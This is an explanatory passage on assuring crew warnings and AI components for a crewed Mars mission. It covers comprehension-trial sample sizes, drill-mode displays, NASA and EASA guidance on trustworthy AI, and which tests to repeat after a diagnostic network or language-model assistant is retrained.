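Even a good message could easily fail the comprehension trial. If only 1 per cent of people would misunderstand the warning, there is still a 45 per cent chance that at least one of the 59 does, and the message fails. The programme could instead plan to test 93 people and allow one error, which gives the same upper bound of 5 per cent on the rate of misunderstanding.

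The team must choose how many people to test before the trial starts. Suppose it tests 59 people, sees one error and only then adds 34 more. A message with a true error rate of 5 per cent would now have about a 7.5 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5. If the wording changes, the team must also start again with new people, since the old participants know the answer.

The crew will need practice on the way to Mars, and drills can show whether they still understand the warning after six months. V2 10153 requires an explicit command to switch a system between simulation, test and operational modes, which reduces the risk of starting a drill by accident. A programme should also require that every screen shows "DRILL" during a drill and that a real alert ends it. Otherwise, astronauts may mistake a real warning for part of the drill.

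### When a learned component changes

These results apply to the version the team tested. NASA requires crew trials throughout design and development (V2 3101) and lets programmes update their task analysis after certification, but neither rule covers which trials to repeat if engineers retrain a neural network during the mission.

Aviation regulators are working on more specific guidance. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

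EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper in June that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and to advanced automation that may run with nobody present. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is a proposal for aviation and does not bind spacecraft programmes, but they face the same problem.

EASA (2026) summarises the evidence it expects in a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities. Developers should show how they selected and labelled their data, and test the system in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. After deployment, someone must monitor the system for falling performance and for data that have drifted from the training data. The agency also asks whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong, and how the design handles alerts, explanations, override and training. It adds that simply placing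 a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA also states that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from its data and learning process, so a network retrained on new data is a new component even if its code has not changed. The paper names model updates as a source of risk but does not list the tests to repeat after an update. A workable rule is to repeat every test whose result could depend on the part that changed.

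| Change | Evidence that still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained diagnostic network with the same fixed list of outputs | Sound measurements; a proof that allowed any output at any time | Tests with known and unfamiliar faults, calibration, crew trials of changed advice |
| New language model or standing instructions for the assistant | Tests of stored alerts that the assistant cannot alter | Questions in all their wordings, tests of whether it admits failures, crew trials with the assistant |
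| New wording for one warning | Tests of other messages | Inspection and comprehension trial for that warning |

The proof in the first row still holds because engineers limited the network to a list of possible answers. The assistant has no such list, so after almost any change to it, engineers must repeat most of the tests. This fits EASA's principle that the amount of evidence should match the risk and how far people rely on the output. An astronaut who can check a diagnosis by opening the filter housing relies on the network less than one who follows the assistant's instructions without checking them relies on the assistant.

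Average accuracy is a poor guide to which crew trials need repeating after an update. Suppose the old network diagnosed 150 of 200 test faults correctly and the new one gets 160 right. The new version may have corrected 22 old mistakes and made 12 new ones. If those 12 are all jammed valves, the update has made the manager worse at a fault the crew trusted it to find. Engineers should run both versions on the same recorded faults and compare the results case by case. They can then hold crew trials only for the cases where the advice has changed.

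On the way to Mars, the new version could first run in the background, receiving live data and recording its diagnoses while the crew kept using the old one. This would show how it performs on the real spacecraft, though few faults may occur in that time. It wouldn't show how astronauts respond to its advice, but people on the ground can test that before the switch. The crew should be able to return to the old version, and the update notice should name the faults on which the new one does worse.
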